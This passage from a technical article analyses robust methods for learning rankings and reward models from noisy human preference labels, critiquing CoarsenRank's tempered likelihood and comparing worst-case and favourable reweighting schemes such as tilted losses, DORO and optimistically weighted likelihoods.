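which is always less than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, a hundred rankings count as 50, ten thousand count as 99, and a million still count as slightly under 100. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the expected radius shrinks to zero, $\tau$ approaches 1 and the ordinary posterior returns.

An $\alpha$ of 100 means an expected radius of 0.01, which corresponds to a shift of only about seven percentage points on a single evenly split pair. But the limit of 100 applies to the whole dataset, however many items it contains. If the data compare 490 documents, the information left after tempering amounts to about one comparison for every five documents.

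The approximation also needs many observations of each possible outcome, which ranking datasets rarely contain. In one of Pan and colleagues' datasets, 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 types of sushi. About $6 \times 10^{19}$ such rankings are possible, so an ideal sample would almost never contain the same lists as the observed one. The KL divergence between the two samples is then infinite, so they are not neighbours at any radius. The first version of Pan and colleagues' paper avoids this by allowing any estimate of the divergence that converges to the true value. For sparse data, the tempered likelihood is therefore better understood as a rule taken from the well-sampled case than as the exact result of conditioning on a neighbourhood.

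### Fitting the weights

Pan and colleagues combine the tempered likelihood with three ranking models. CoarsenPL uses Plackett–Luce, CoarsenBT uses Bradley–Terry, and CoarsenTH uses the Thurstone model, in which each item's appeal follows a normal distribution centred on its score. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone versions accept only pairs, so longer rankings must first be split into pairs.

In the Plackett–Luce version, each item $m$ has a positive weight $\theta_m$. The total weight of the items still available at each choice, $\eta$, complicates the likelihood because it appears in every denominator. The expectation–maximisation algorithm removes it by adding an unobserved variable for each choice, which can be thought of as a waiting time. If each available item arrives at random at a rate equal to its weight and the annotator takes the first to arrive, the annotator chooses item $m$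 with probability $\theta_m/\eta$, and the expected wait is $1/\eta$.

The expectation step computes the expected wait $1/\eta$ for each choice from the current weights. The maximisation step then updates each weight. Let $w_m$ be the number of times annotators picked item $m$, and let $A_m$ be the sum of $1/\eta$ over all the choices in which $m$ was on offer. With a Gamma prior that has shape $a$ and rate $b$, the update is

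$$\theta_m \leftarrow \frac{\tau w_m + a - 1}{\tau A_m + b}.$$

Without the prior, the update is the number of picks divided by the total time on offer, the usual estimate of a rate. Pan and colleagues set $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which reduces the update to $\tau w_m/(\tau A_m + 2)$. They also rescale the weights to a fixed sum $C$, which they call calibration. Some items appear in far fewer rankings than others, and they introduced calibration to prevent overfitting and give a unique solution.

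The updates take no more computation than those for an ordinary Plackett–Luce model, because only the value of $\tau$ differs. On a dataset of 12,728 comparisons, CoarsenPL took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.35 for the ordinary model fitted by the same algorithm (PL-EM), 3.8 for CrowdBT and 36.6 for PeerGrader. On a dataset made of 100 copies of this one, CoarsenPL took about two minutes and PeerGrader almost two hours.

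### Choosing α

To set $\alpha$ without an answer key, Pan and colleagues use the deviance information criterion (DIC), which balances fit against complexity. For each candidate $\alpha$, they draw 50 samples of the weights from the posterior. The fit $f$ is the average log-likelihood of the data over those samples. The complexity $g$ is the log-likelihood at the average weights minus $f$, which is large when the posterior is wide. They choose the $\alpha$ where $g - f$ is lowest or levels off.

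On all four of their datasets, the curve fell steeply at first and then flattened. A short calculation shows why this is likely to happen whether or not the data are corrupted. Suppose the posterior is roughly normal, the prior is weak and the model has $k$ free parameters. Tempering multiplies the posterior variance by $1/\tau$, which lowers the average log-likelihood by $k/2\tau$ from its maximum $\hat{\ell}$. Then $f = \hat{\ell} - k/2\tau$ and $g = k/2\tau$, so

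$$g - f = -\hat{\ell} + \frac{k}{\tau} = -\hat{\ell} + k\left(1 + \frac{N}{\alpha}\right).$$

This expression always falls as $\alpha$ grows, and it flattens as the tempered posterior approaches the ordinary one. The criterion rewards fit to the observed labels, including their errors, so it gives little information about how far those labels are from ideal ones. The analyst has to judge by eye where the curve flattens.

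### Results on four datasets

Pan and colleagues tested the methods on four sets of real rankings, one of which they corrupted themselves.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Rankings | Items in each | Rankings per annotator | Source of the reference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readlevel | 490 text excerpts | 624 | 12,728 | 2 | 1–42 | Domain expert |
| SUSHI | 100 types of sushi | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 1 | Plackett–Luce fit to the original data |
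| BabyFace | 18 images of children's expressions | 41 | 3,074 | 3 | 60 or more | Agreement of most workers |
| PeerGrading | 79 group submissions | 219 | 3,619 | 2 or 3 | 2–26 | Six teaching assistants |

The paper's table lists 219 items and 79 users for PeerGrading, but its text describes 219 students grading 79 submissions. Only the text's figures are consistent with a maximum of 26 rankings per person, because 79 users would have had to supply an average of 46 each.

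The Readlevel data are the comparisons Chen and colleagues used to test CrowdBT. For SUSHI, the researchers replaced 2,000 of the 5,000 lists with random ones and measured how well each method recovered the order obtained by fitting an ordinary Plackett–Luce model to the original lists. This task favours methods based on Plackett–Luce. The corruption is also mild, because random lists do not favour any particular item.

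The scores below are Kendall's tau similarities to the reference order, which equal 1 minus the ranking error.

| Method | Readlevel | SUSHI | BabyFace | PeerGrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce, gradient descent | 0.6853 | 0.8554 | 0.8824 | 0.8023 |
| PL-EM | 0.6879 | 0.8578 | 0.8824 | 0.8014 |
| CrowdBT | 0.6944 | 0.8765 | 0.9085 | 0.8060 |
| PeerGrader | 0.6965 | 0.8588 | **0.9150** | 0.8040 |
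| CoarsenTH | 0.6897 | 0.8731 | 0.9085 | 0.8095 |
| CoarsenBT | **0.7436** | 0.8740 | 0.8889 | 0.8117 |
| CoarsenPL | **0.7436** | **0.8970** | 0.9020 | **0.8130** |

CoarsenPL beat PL-EM on every dataset, by 5.6 percentage points on Readlevel, 3.9 on SUSHI, 2.0 on BabyFace and 1.2 on PeerGrading. But PeerGrader and CrowdBT both beat CoarsenPL on BabyFace and CoarsenTH on Readlevel, so the table does not support Pan and colleagues' description of the coarsened methods as consistently better than the other baselines.

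The paper gives standard deviations for the running times but no standard errors or confidence intervals for these scores, so readers cannot tell how far the gains exceed the variation that a different sample of annotators would produce. On BabyFace, which has 18 images, CoarsenPL's gain over PL-EM is three of 153 pairs, the effect of moving one image three places. On PeerGrading the gain is about 36 of 3,081 pairs, which could result from moving a single submission 36 places. The gains on Readlevel (about 6,700 of 119,805 pairs) and SUSHI (about 194 of 4,950) are harder to attribute to chance, but the SUSHI result seems to come from a single random choice of which lists to replace, and that choice could easily have been repeated.

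Pan and colleagues attribute the small gains of CrowdBT and PeerGrader on Readlevel, SUSHI and PeerGrading to a shortage of labels, writing that each user provides "almost one preference". This is true only of SUSHI, since Readlevel averages about 20 comparisons per worker and PeerGrading about 17 rankings per student.

BabyFace provides a better test of the claim about scarce labels, because the researchers discarded more and more of its data. At the smallest size, each worker supplied 1.19 rankings on average. CoarsenTH and CoarsenBT scored 0.882, compared with 0.850 for PeerGrader, 0.830 for CoarsenPL, 0.784 for CrowdBT and 0.693 for PL-EM. By about 12 rankings per worker, CrowdBT and PeerGrader had caught up with the best coarsened methods. These results broadly support the claim, but CoarsenPL, the version Pan and colleagues recommend, scored lower than PeerGrader when labels were scarcest.

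These results are also noisy. The gradient-descent version of Plackett–Luce's score fell by three pairs when the researchers roughly doubled the smallest sample, a drop as large as CoarsenPL's advantage over PL-EM on the full data. CoarsenTH and CoarsenBT scored exactly the same at every size from 1% to 32% of the data, which is surprising because both methods are supposed to learn from the data. The averages also imply 21 workers, not the 41 listed.

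### Why tempering alone cannot change the ranking

Raising a likelihood to a positive power $\tau$ multiplies its logarithm by $\tau$, so the same weights maximise it. Under a flat prior, the most probable weights and the ranking they imply are therefore the same for every positive $\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ only increases the uncertainty around them.

For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 annotators choose A over B. The ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate of the score gap is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.07. Coarsening with $\alpha = 100$ leaves the estimate at 0.85 but raises the standard error to 0.23. With a million annotators and the same split, the ordinary standard error would drop to 0.002, while the coarsened one could not fall below 0.22. The larger standard error may better reflect how much is known, and it could help decide which pairs need more labels. Coarsening does not correct any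 annotator's mistake, because the neighbourhood extends in every direction around the observed data.

Coarsening can change the answer when the analysis compares models of different complexity. In one of Miller and Dunson's examples, the data come from two groups with slightly skewed distributions, and the model describes each group with a symmetric normal curve. Under the ordinary posterior, the estimated number of groups keeps growing with the sample, because extra curves capture the skew, while under the coarsened posterior it settles at two. The tied vote example also compares models of different complexity, one with no free parameters and the other with one. A ranking model with a fixed number of parameters involves no such comparison.

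$\tau$ also affects the best estimate when the prior is informative. $\pi(\theta)\,L(\theta)^\tau$ and $\pi(\theta)^{1/\tau} L(\theta)$ reach their maximum at the same $\theta$, so tempering with $\tau = 0.091$ has the same effect on the estimate as raising the prior to the eleventh power. If the prior pulls all scores towards each other, tempering pulls them closer still, which can help when data are scarce. A researcher could get the same estimate from ordinary regularisation with a stronger penalty.

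Pan and colleagues' prior does not do this once the weights have a fixed sum. The Gamma(1,2) density is proportional to $e^{-2\theta_m}$, so the joint prior over all the weights is proportional to $e^{-2\sum_m \theta_m} = e^{-2C}$, which is the same for every set of weights that sums to $C$. The most probable weights with that sum would therefore give the ordinary Plackett–Luce ranking for any $\alpha$. Yet CoarsenPL and PL-EM, which differ only in $\tau$, produced different rankings on all four datasets.

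### How rescaling lets α affect the ranking

The likely explanation is that the algorithm updates the weights as if their sum were free and then rescales them, which does not give the most probable weights with a fixed sum. The algorithm printed in the first version of the paper rescales after every update. The later version omits this step from its printed algorithm, but compares accuracy at each iteration with and without rescaling and finds that the two diverge. Rescaling only at the end could not cause this, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

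Pan and colleagues do not work out where these repeated steps lead, but it follows from their update rule. Suppose the weights have settled. Each one then equals its updated value multiplied by a common factor $\lambda$ that restores the sum to $C$:

$$\theta_m(\tau A_m + 2) = \lambda \tau w_m.$$

Now add this equation up over all items. The picks $w_m$ sum to $S$, the total number of picks in the data. The products $\theta_m A_m$ also sum to $S$, because at each choice the weights on offer, divided by their total $\eta$, sum to one. This gives $\tau S + 2C = \lambda \tau S$, so $\lambda = 1 + 2C/(\tau S)$. Substituting $\lambda$ back and rearranging yields

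$$w_m - \theta_m A_m = \frac{2}{\tau}\left(\theta_m - \frac{C\,w_m}{S}\right).$$

The left side is the number of times annotators picked item $m$ minus the expected number under the model. This difference is zero for every item at the ordinary maximum of the likelihood. The bracket on the right is zero when an item's weight is proportional to its number of picks. When $\tau$ is small, the factor $2/\tau$ is large, so the bracket must be close to zero and the weights become nearly proportional to the pick counts.

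Raw pick counts can give a poor ranking. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 18 of 20. The ordinary fit ranks A first, with weights for A, B and C in the ratio 21 : 9 : 1. But annotators picked B 21 times and A only 7 times, because B took part in three times as many comparisons. With $C = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 10$, which makes $\tau = 0.25$, solving the equation gives weights of 0.65 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.09 for C, so B comes first. A and B switch places at a $\tau$ of about 0.36.

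Longer rankings make pick counts even cruder. A ranking of ten items contains nine picks, one for each item except the last, so first place and ninth place count equally. When the weights are close to the pick counts, an item's position depends heavily on how often it was offered.

The strength of the pull depends on $\alpha$ and $C$. The later version of the paper sets $C$ to half the number of items, which makes the average weight 0.5. The first version gives half the number of rankings, although it describes $C$ as depending on the number of items. On Readlevel, with the later setting, an average excerpt appears in 52 comparisons and has an $A_m$ of roughly 52. Dividing the update rule by $\tau$ shows that the prior adds $2/\tau$ to $A_m$. This term is about 257 when $\alpha = 100$, 27 when $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and 5 when $\alpha = 10{,}000$, compared with 2 in PL-EM. The pull would not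 disappear even with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over the items, because $2/\tau$ grows in proportion to the data.

Two of Pan and colleagues' results fit this account. Without rescaling, both CoarsenPL and PL-EM agreed best with the reference order in the first few iterations and then got worse. Pan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which rescaling prevents. The update rule suggests a more specific reason. Without rescaling, the sum of the weights keeps shrinking, so the waiting times in $A_m$ grow and the prior's constant 2 becomes negligible. The algorithm then drifts towards the ordinary maximum-likelihood ranking. Rescaling holds the sum fixed, which preserves the pull towards pick counts.

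The other result is CoarsenTH's score on Readlevel, where every ranking is a pair. Pan and colleagues make the Thurstone model easier to fit by replacing its normal curve with a logistic one, which turns it into a Bradley–Terry model with a different scale. CoarsenTH and CoarsenBT therefore temper essentially the same likelihood, but CoarsenTH uses gradient descent and different regularisation, with no rescaling. CoarsenTH scored 0.690, close to the 0.685 of the untempered model fitted by gradient descent, while CoarsenBT scored 0.744. This suggests that most of the gain on Readlevel came from how tempering interacts with rescaling rather than from tempering itself, although the two variants may also have used different values of $\alpha$.

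The gain could still be useful. Pulling estimates towards a simple count can reduce noise, and the Readlevel reference order came from an expert who had no part in the fitting. But regularisation, rather than the argument about neighbourhoods, would explain the gain. A direct test would be to rank the excerpts by raw pick counts, or by the share of comparisons each one won, but Pan and colleagues report neither baseline. Another test would be to maximise the tempered likelihood with the sum of the weights held fixed, which should reproduce the ordinary ranking at every $\alpha$.

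### When the ideal rankings are far away

All of this assumes that a single ranking lies close to the data, which Pan and colleagues call mild misspecification. The three annotators described earlier, whose rankings form a cycle, violate this assumption. The closest Plackett–Luce model gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6, while the data give three of those orders a probability of 1/3 each, so the KL divergence between them is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A neighbourhood would therefore need a radius of at least 0.69 to include any Plackett–Luce model. A neighbourhood of that size around a 70–30 vote would contain results as different as an 83–17 majority for the other response.

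Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that if the required radius is very large, the model is completely wrong and cannot yield a meaningful result. They also state that CoarsenRank, like ordinary methods and most other robust ones, will not produce a reliable ranking when preferences significantly violate the homogeneity assumption. They leave populations with more than one true ranking to future work.

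## Should a dissenting label count for more or for less?

CoarsenRank averages over the whole neighbourhood of the data. Another option is to train on a single distribution from that neighbourhood. Worst-case reweighting picks the distribution with the largest loss, which gives more weight to labels that the model fits badly. Those labels lose weight under favourable reweighting, which picks the distribution with the smallest loss. Researchers describe both methods as robust, although they have opposite effects on a reward model.

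### Deriving the two sets of weights

Suppose a dataset has $N$ labels with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$. Ordinary training gives each label a weight of $1/N$. Let $q$ be any other set of non-negative weights that sum to one. Its KL divergence from equal weights is $\sum_i q_i \ln (N q_i)$. Charging a price $\lambda$ per unit of divergence is easier than setting a fixed radius, and it turns the worst case into

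$$\max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \lambda \sum_i q_i \ln (N q_i) \Big\}.$$

Now define $Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ and $q^*_i = e^{\ell_i/\lambda}/(NZ)$. Taking logarithms gives $\ell_i = \lambda \ln (N q^*_i) + \lambda \ln Z$, and putting this into the bracket leaves

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{q^*_i}.$$

The last sum is the KL divergence of $q$ from $q^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore $\lambda \ln Z$, at $q = q^*$. The favourable case minimises the weighted loss plus the price, so the same steps apply with $-\ell_i$ in place of $\ell_i$. The results are

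$$L_{\text{worst}} = \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big], \quad q_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\lambda}; \qquad L_{\text{fav}} = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\lambda}\big], \quad q_i \propto e^{-\ell_i/\lambda},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the plain average over the labels.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) writes both as a single "tilted" loss, $\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{t\ell}]$, with $t = 1/\lambda$ for the worst case and $t = -1/\lambda$ for the favourable one. The gradient of this loss is the average of the individual gradients under the weights above, so training only has to recompute the weights at each step. As $\lambda$ grows, both losses approach the ordinary average. As it shrinks towards zero, the worst-case loss approaches the largest single loss and the favourable loss approaches the smallest.

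Each label's weight is relative to the weights of the other labels, so each training step needs several labels. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) points out that with one label per step, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving ordinary training. With small batches, a label's weight also depends on which other labels are in its batch.

### Ten comparisons

Take ten comparisons of different responses. The model agrees with nine of the labels and gives each a loss of 0.2, which means that it assigned them a probability of 82%. The tenth label has a loss of 2.0 and a probability of 14%. At $\lambda = 1$, the worst-case weight of the dissenting label is

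$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{9e^{0.2} + e^{2.0}} = \frac{7.39}{10.99 + 7.39} = 40\%,$$

and its favourable weight is

$$\frac{e^{-2.0}}{9e^{-0.2} + e^{-2.0}} = \frac{0.135}{7.37 + 0.135} = 1.8\%.$$

In ordinary training it is 10%. The average loss is 0.38 in ordinary training, 0.61 with the worst-case formula and 0.29 with the favourable one.

| $\lambda$ | Worst case | Ordinary | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
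| 5 | 14% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 0.3% |

The same $\lambda$ gives a different radius in each direction. At $\lambda = 1$, the worst-case weights lie at a KL divergence of 0.31 from equal weights, and the favourable weights at 0.05. Removing the dissenting label would require a radius of 0.11, and putting all the weight on it would require 2.30.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are therefore proportional to $1/p$ in the worst case and to $p$ in the favourable one. In ordinary training, a label that contradicts a score gap of 5 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.99 on that gap. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, reweighting changes this to 148 in the worst case and 0.007 in the favourable case. Favourable reweighting discounts surprising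 labels much as RE-PO does, and has the same weakness when the model is confidently wrong, but it doesn't estimate annotators' reliability.

### What happens to a divided vote

For the earlier pair with 70 votes for A and 30 for B, both formulas have exact solutions. Ordinary training sets the score gap to $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$. Worst-case reweighting sets it to

$$\frac{\ln(7/3)}{1 + 1/\lambda},$$

which is 0.42 at $\lambda = 1$, as if the vote had been about 60–40. Favourable reweighting changes the plus sign to a minus, so at $\lambda = 2$ the gap is 1.69, as if the vote had been about 84–16. At $\lambda = 1$ the gap grows without limit, just as it does when a developer takes a majority vote before training.

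Below $\lambda = 1$, the favourable loss has two low points, one with A far ahead and one with B far ahead. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that starts out giving A less than a 30% chance will move towards B, even though 70% of the labels favour A. Li and colleagues' theory explains why positive and negative $t$ differ. If the individual losses are strongly convex, the tilted loss is also strongly convex for positive $t$ and so has a single minimum, but there is no such guarantee for negative $t$.

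Unlike tempering, reweighting can change the order of the responses. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with a weak response C, and 6 prefer C. Another 100 compare B with C, and 14 prefer C. Fifty more compare A with B directly, and 30 prefer B. Ordinary training puts B ahead of A by about 0.06. Worst-case reweighting at $\lambda = 1$ puts A ahead by about 0.04, because it gives more weight to surprising votes such as those for C, and more than twice as many annotators preferred C to B as preferred C to A.

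### A neglected view or a mistake

The right weight for the dissenting label depends on why the tenth annotator disagreed. A weight of 10% may be too little if the annotator belongs to a group that the pool underrepresents, but it is too much if the annotator misread the prompt. Raising or lowering the weight therefore requires a judgement about the cause of the dissent, which can't be determined from the ten comparisons or the losses.

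Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, connect the choice to timing. Assuming the worst case suits a change that comes after training, such as a new population of users, because the model is already fixed by then and the developer has to prepare for the most damaging change in advance. If the data were contaminated before training, the favourable case is more suitable, and the developer tries to undo the damage by searching for a plausible clean dataset close to the observed one. Both approaches can apply to preference data, since annotators make errors and the eventual users may differ from the annotators.

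The argument for the favourable case is weaker. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) objects that minimising over the neighbourhood is the opposite of classical robust optimisation, and that its advocates defend it mainly by its resemblance to established robust estimators. If the clean distribution lies inside the neighbourhood, the largest loss there is an upper limit on the loss under the clean distribution, but the smallest loss is not.

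*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2024) supplies some of the missing theory. It bounds the gap between the true average loss and the tilted loss for negative $t$, even when individual losses have no upper limit. If the losses have a finite second moment, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The paper also gives guarantees for training data with noisy outliers. These results concern the size of the loss, so they cannot show that a particular high-loss label was a mistake.

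### How the choice of divergence changes the weights

With KL divergence, a label's worst-case weight grows exponentially with its loss. If the dissenting label's loss were 20 instead of 2, its worst-case weight at $\lambda = 1$ would be almost 100%. With other divergences, the weight grows more slowly.

The chi-squared divergence is half the average squared change in the weights, measured relative to equal weights. With a price of $\lambda$, the worst case multiplies each label's ordinary weight by

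$$1 + \frac{\ell_i - \bar{\ell}}{\lambda},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss, as long as no weight falls below zero. In the ten comparisons at $\lambda = 1$, the dissenting label's weight rises to 26%. In the favourable case the plus sign becomes a minus, which would make the weight negative, so the method sets it to zero. KL weights can become tiny but never reach zero.

With total variation, the radius is the amount of weight that moves. The worst case takes weight from the labels with the smallest losses and gives it to the one with the largest, and the favourable case does the reverse. A radius of 0.1 raises the dissenting label from 10% to 20% or lowers it to zero. Only the order of the losses affects how the weight moves, so a loss of 20 has the same effect as a loss of 2.

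| Neighbourhood | Setting | Dissenting label, worst case | Dissenting label, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $\lambda = 1$ | 40% | 1.8% |
| Chi-squared | $\lambda = 1$ | 26% | 0% |
| Total variation | radius 0.1 | 20% | 0% |

The rows use different scales, so they show the form of the weights but not which divergence is strongest. For a small radius, smooth divergences such as KL and chi-squared share the same approximation, which Blanchet and colleagues give. In it, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation, and the weights are linear in $\ell_i - \bar{\ell}$.

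A Wasserstein neighbourhood changes the data points themselves. Its radius is the average cost of moving them, for example the distance between a response's original features and its altered ones. Suppose the score is a linear function of the features with coefficients $\theta$, and no label may change. According to a theorem that Blanchet and colleagues cite, the worst-case logistic loss is then

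$$\bar{\ell} + \delta \lVert \theta \rVert,$$

where $\delta$ is the radius and the norm depends on how the cost measures distance. Every label keeps its weight of $1/N$, and the penalty shrinks all the scores. This protects against small changes in wording or style, but it does not single out dissenting labels. They would be affected directly only if the neighbourhood also allowed labels to flip at some finite cost.

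### DORO and the problem of outliers

Worst-case training raises the weight of any label with a high loss, including wrong ones. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They compared ordinary training with two worst-case methods, one based on the chi-squared divergence and the other on conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR minimises the average loss over the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the data, which caps each weight at $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary value. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the dissenting label among the ten comparisons would get 50% of the total weight.

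Both worst-case methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training on COMPAS, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes over the data. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 of the 5,049 examples, worst-case training was stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but the worst-case methods did much worse.

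The flipped labels are more convincing evidence than the deleted examples, because the researchers knew the flipped labels were wrong. The deleted examples were those a model fitted worst, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove good data and keep bad data. In a preference dataset, the same procedure would delete consistent minority views along with careless answers.

Their repair, Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization (DORO), combines both directions. At each step it drops the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels in a batch with the highest losses, then applies worst-case weights to the rest. In a batch of 1,000 labels with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR version discards the 10 labels with the highest losses and trains on the next 99. It rounds the number of discarded labels down, so with the same $\varepsilon$ it discards nothing from a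 batch smaller than 100. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the trimming as an "optimistic" layer on top of a pessimistic method.

Zhai and colleagues also used CelebA, with 162,770 training photographs of faces, and CivilComments-Wilds, with 269,038 training comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the lowest percentage accuracy among several overlapping groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

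| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.83 ± 0.18 | 53.94 ± 2.02 | 64.62 ± 2.48 |
| CVaR | 68.22 ± 0.30 | 66.44 ± 2.34 | 63.90 ± 4.42 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.11 ± 0.05 | 72.17 ± 3.14 | 68.00 ± 2.10 |
| Chi-squared | 67.32 ± 0.60 | 67.76 ± 3.22 | 65.55 ± 1.51 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.22 ± 0.11 | 68.33 ± 1.79 | 67.19 ± 2.51 |

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though the intervals overlap in three. Average accuracy did not improve every time, despite the claim that it did. With chi-squared on CelebA, it fell from 83.85% to 82.18%, while ordinary training reached 95.01%. DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy between passes fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-squared. All these results depended on choosing the final model by its worst-group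 accuracy on validation data with known group membership. The researchers found no satisfactory way to choose a model without knowing group membership.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises DORO because the algorithm has no proof of convergence and its trimming rule can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data. DORO has a further problem with preference data because it assumes that mistakes have higher losses than neglected views. A careless click on a close comparison has a loss near 0.7, but a sincere minority preference on a lopsided one may have a loss of 3, so DORO would discard the sincere label first.

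### Optimistically weighted likelihoods

Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, develop the favourable direction more fully. They use total variation instead of KL to set the size of the neighbourhood, and keep KL for measuring how well the model fits. Their optimistically weighted likelihood (OWL) solves

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q:\, \mathrm{TV}(Q, F) \le \varepsilon} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta),$$

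where $F$ is the observed distribution and $P_\theta$ is the model. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the weights within the radius that bring the data closest to the current model, then refits the model to the weighted data.

When the same outcomes recur often, OWL lowers the weight of those that are more common than the model predicts, rather than of every improbable outcome. If votes split 70–30 and the model predicts 70–30, the divergence is zero, so the 30 dissenting votes keep their full weight. Favourable KL reweighting would still shrink their weight and inflate the gap between the two sides.

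This advantage mostly disappears for reward models, since each prompt has its own pair of responses and few labels. Dewaskar and colleagues adapt OWL to such data by choosing weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

within the same radius. Apart from the limit on how much weight can move, this is favourable KL reweighting at $\lambda = 1$. In the ten comparisons, a radius of 0.05 lowers the dissenting label to 5%, and any radius above 0.082 leaves it at 1.8%. On the 70–30 pair, a radius of 0.1 produces a gap of 1.39, as if the vote had been 80–20. The researchers have no theory for this version, although it did well in their tests.

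OWL is closely related to coarsening. If the model is $P_\theta$, the chance that a sample of size $n$ looks like another distribution $Q$ is roughly $e^{-n D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| P_\theta)}$. With a large sample, the distribution closest to the model therefore dominates the average over the neighbourhood. Dewaskar and colleagues prove that maximising the coarsened likelihood with a fixed total variation radius then gives approximately the same answer as OWL. CoarsenRank uses a KL neighbourhood with an exponential prior on the radius, so coarsening there leads to a tempered likelihood instead of reweighting.

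Their simulations included logistic regression, the model most closely related to Bradley–Terry. They corrupted part of the training data in three datasets (one simulated, one of handwritten digits and one of spam emails), concentrating on the examples that an ordinary model fitted best. OWL was more accurate than the alternatives on all three, but an older reweighting method did slightly better at estimating the mean of a normal distribution. OWL needs a weight for every data point, and the researchers say that handling datasets too large for a computer's memory is an open problem.

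The three annotators whose rankings form a cycle show a limit of the approach. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses equal scores. With all pairs weighted equally, its total variation distance from the annotators' two-thirds majorities is 0.167. Another Bradley–Terry model reduces the distance to 0.156 by matching two of the majorities exactly, but it gives the response preferred by the third majority only a 20% chance of winning. There are three such models, each ranking a different response first. With a radius of 0.156, OWL's best solution is any one of them, so it treats a genuine two-thirds majority as contamination.

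### Sampling error and misspecification need different radii

A neighbourhood can cover two sources of error. One is chance variation in a finite sample, which shrinks as labels accumulate. For $N$ votes between two responses, a KL radius of about $1.92/N$ covers this variation 95% of the time. The radius is 0.019 with 100 votes and 0.00019 with 10,000.

More data from the same source does not reduce misspecification. If an arbitrary 5% of labels are wrong, the observed distribution can lie up to 0.05 from the clean one in total variation, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. CoarsenRank's expected radius of $1/\alpha$ also does not depend on the number of rankings. A developer who shrinks the radius as the dataset grows will eventually treat careless labels as exact.

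*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) uses a KL neighbourhood for sampling error and a separate one for noise and misspecification, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every data point to move a little and a small share to move anywhere. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) discusses a proposal to include every model that a sample of the available size could not reliably distinguish from the fitted one. According to the article, this set is harder to calibrate than it sounds. It also shrinks as the sample grows, so it does not cover errors that more data would not remove.

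OWL estimates the misspecification from the data. As $\varepsilon$ increases, the best achievable divergence falls until the neighbourhood reaches the model, after which it stays at zero. Dewaskar and colleagues choose the $\varepsilon$ where this curve bends most sharply. In a study of small loans to 16,560 Mexican households, the bend was at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. OWL gave less weight to about 1% of households, those with extreme profits or losses, and the estimated effect of the loans became stable.

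The bend appears only if the model cannot reproduce the errors. Bradley–Terry fits any divided vote between two responses perfectly, so the curve is zero from the start and the method gives a radius of zero. But errors may have turned an 80–20 vote into a 70–30 vote. Detecting them requires conflicts across several responses, a reward model too simple to fit each pair separately, or outside information about the annotators.

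### Using measured disagreement as the radius

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) calculates the radius from the annotators' disagreements, without requiring the correct answers or an error model. The neighbourhood contains each annotator's way of labelling and every mixture of them. Its diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. If all annotators label the same kinds of items and each always gives the same answer to the same item, the diameter equals the highest disagreement rate between any two annotators.

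The disagreement rate has to be estimated from a sample. With $K$ annotators who all label the same $n$ items, the estimate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

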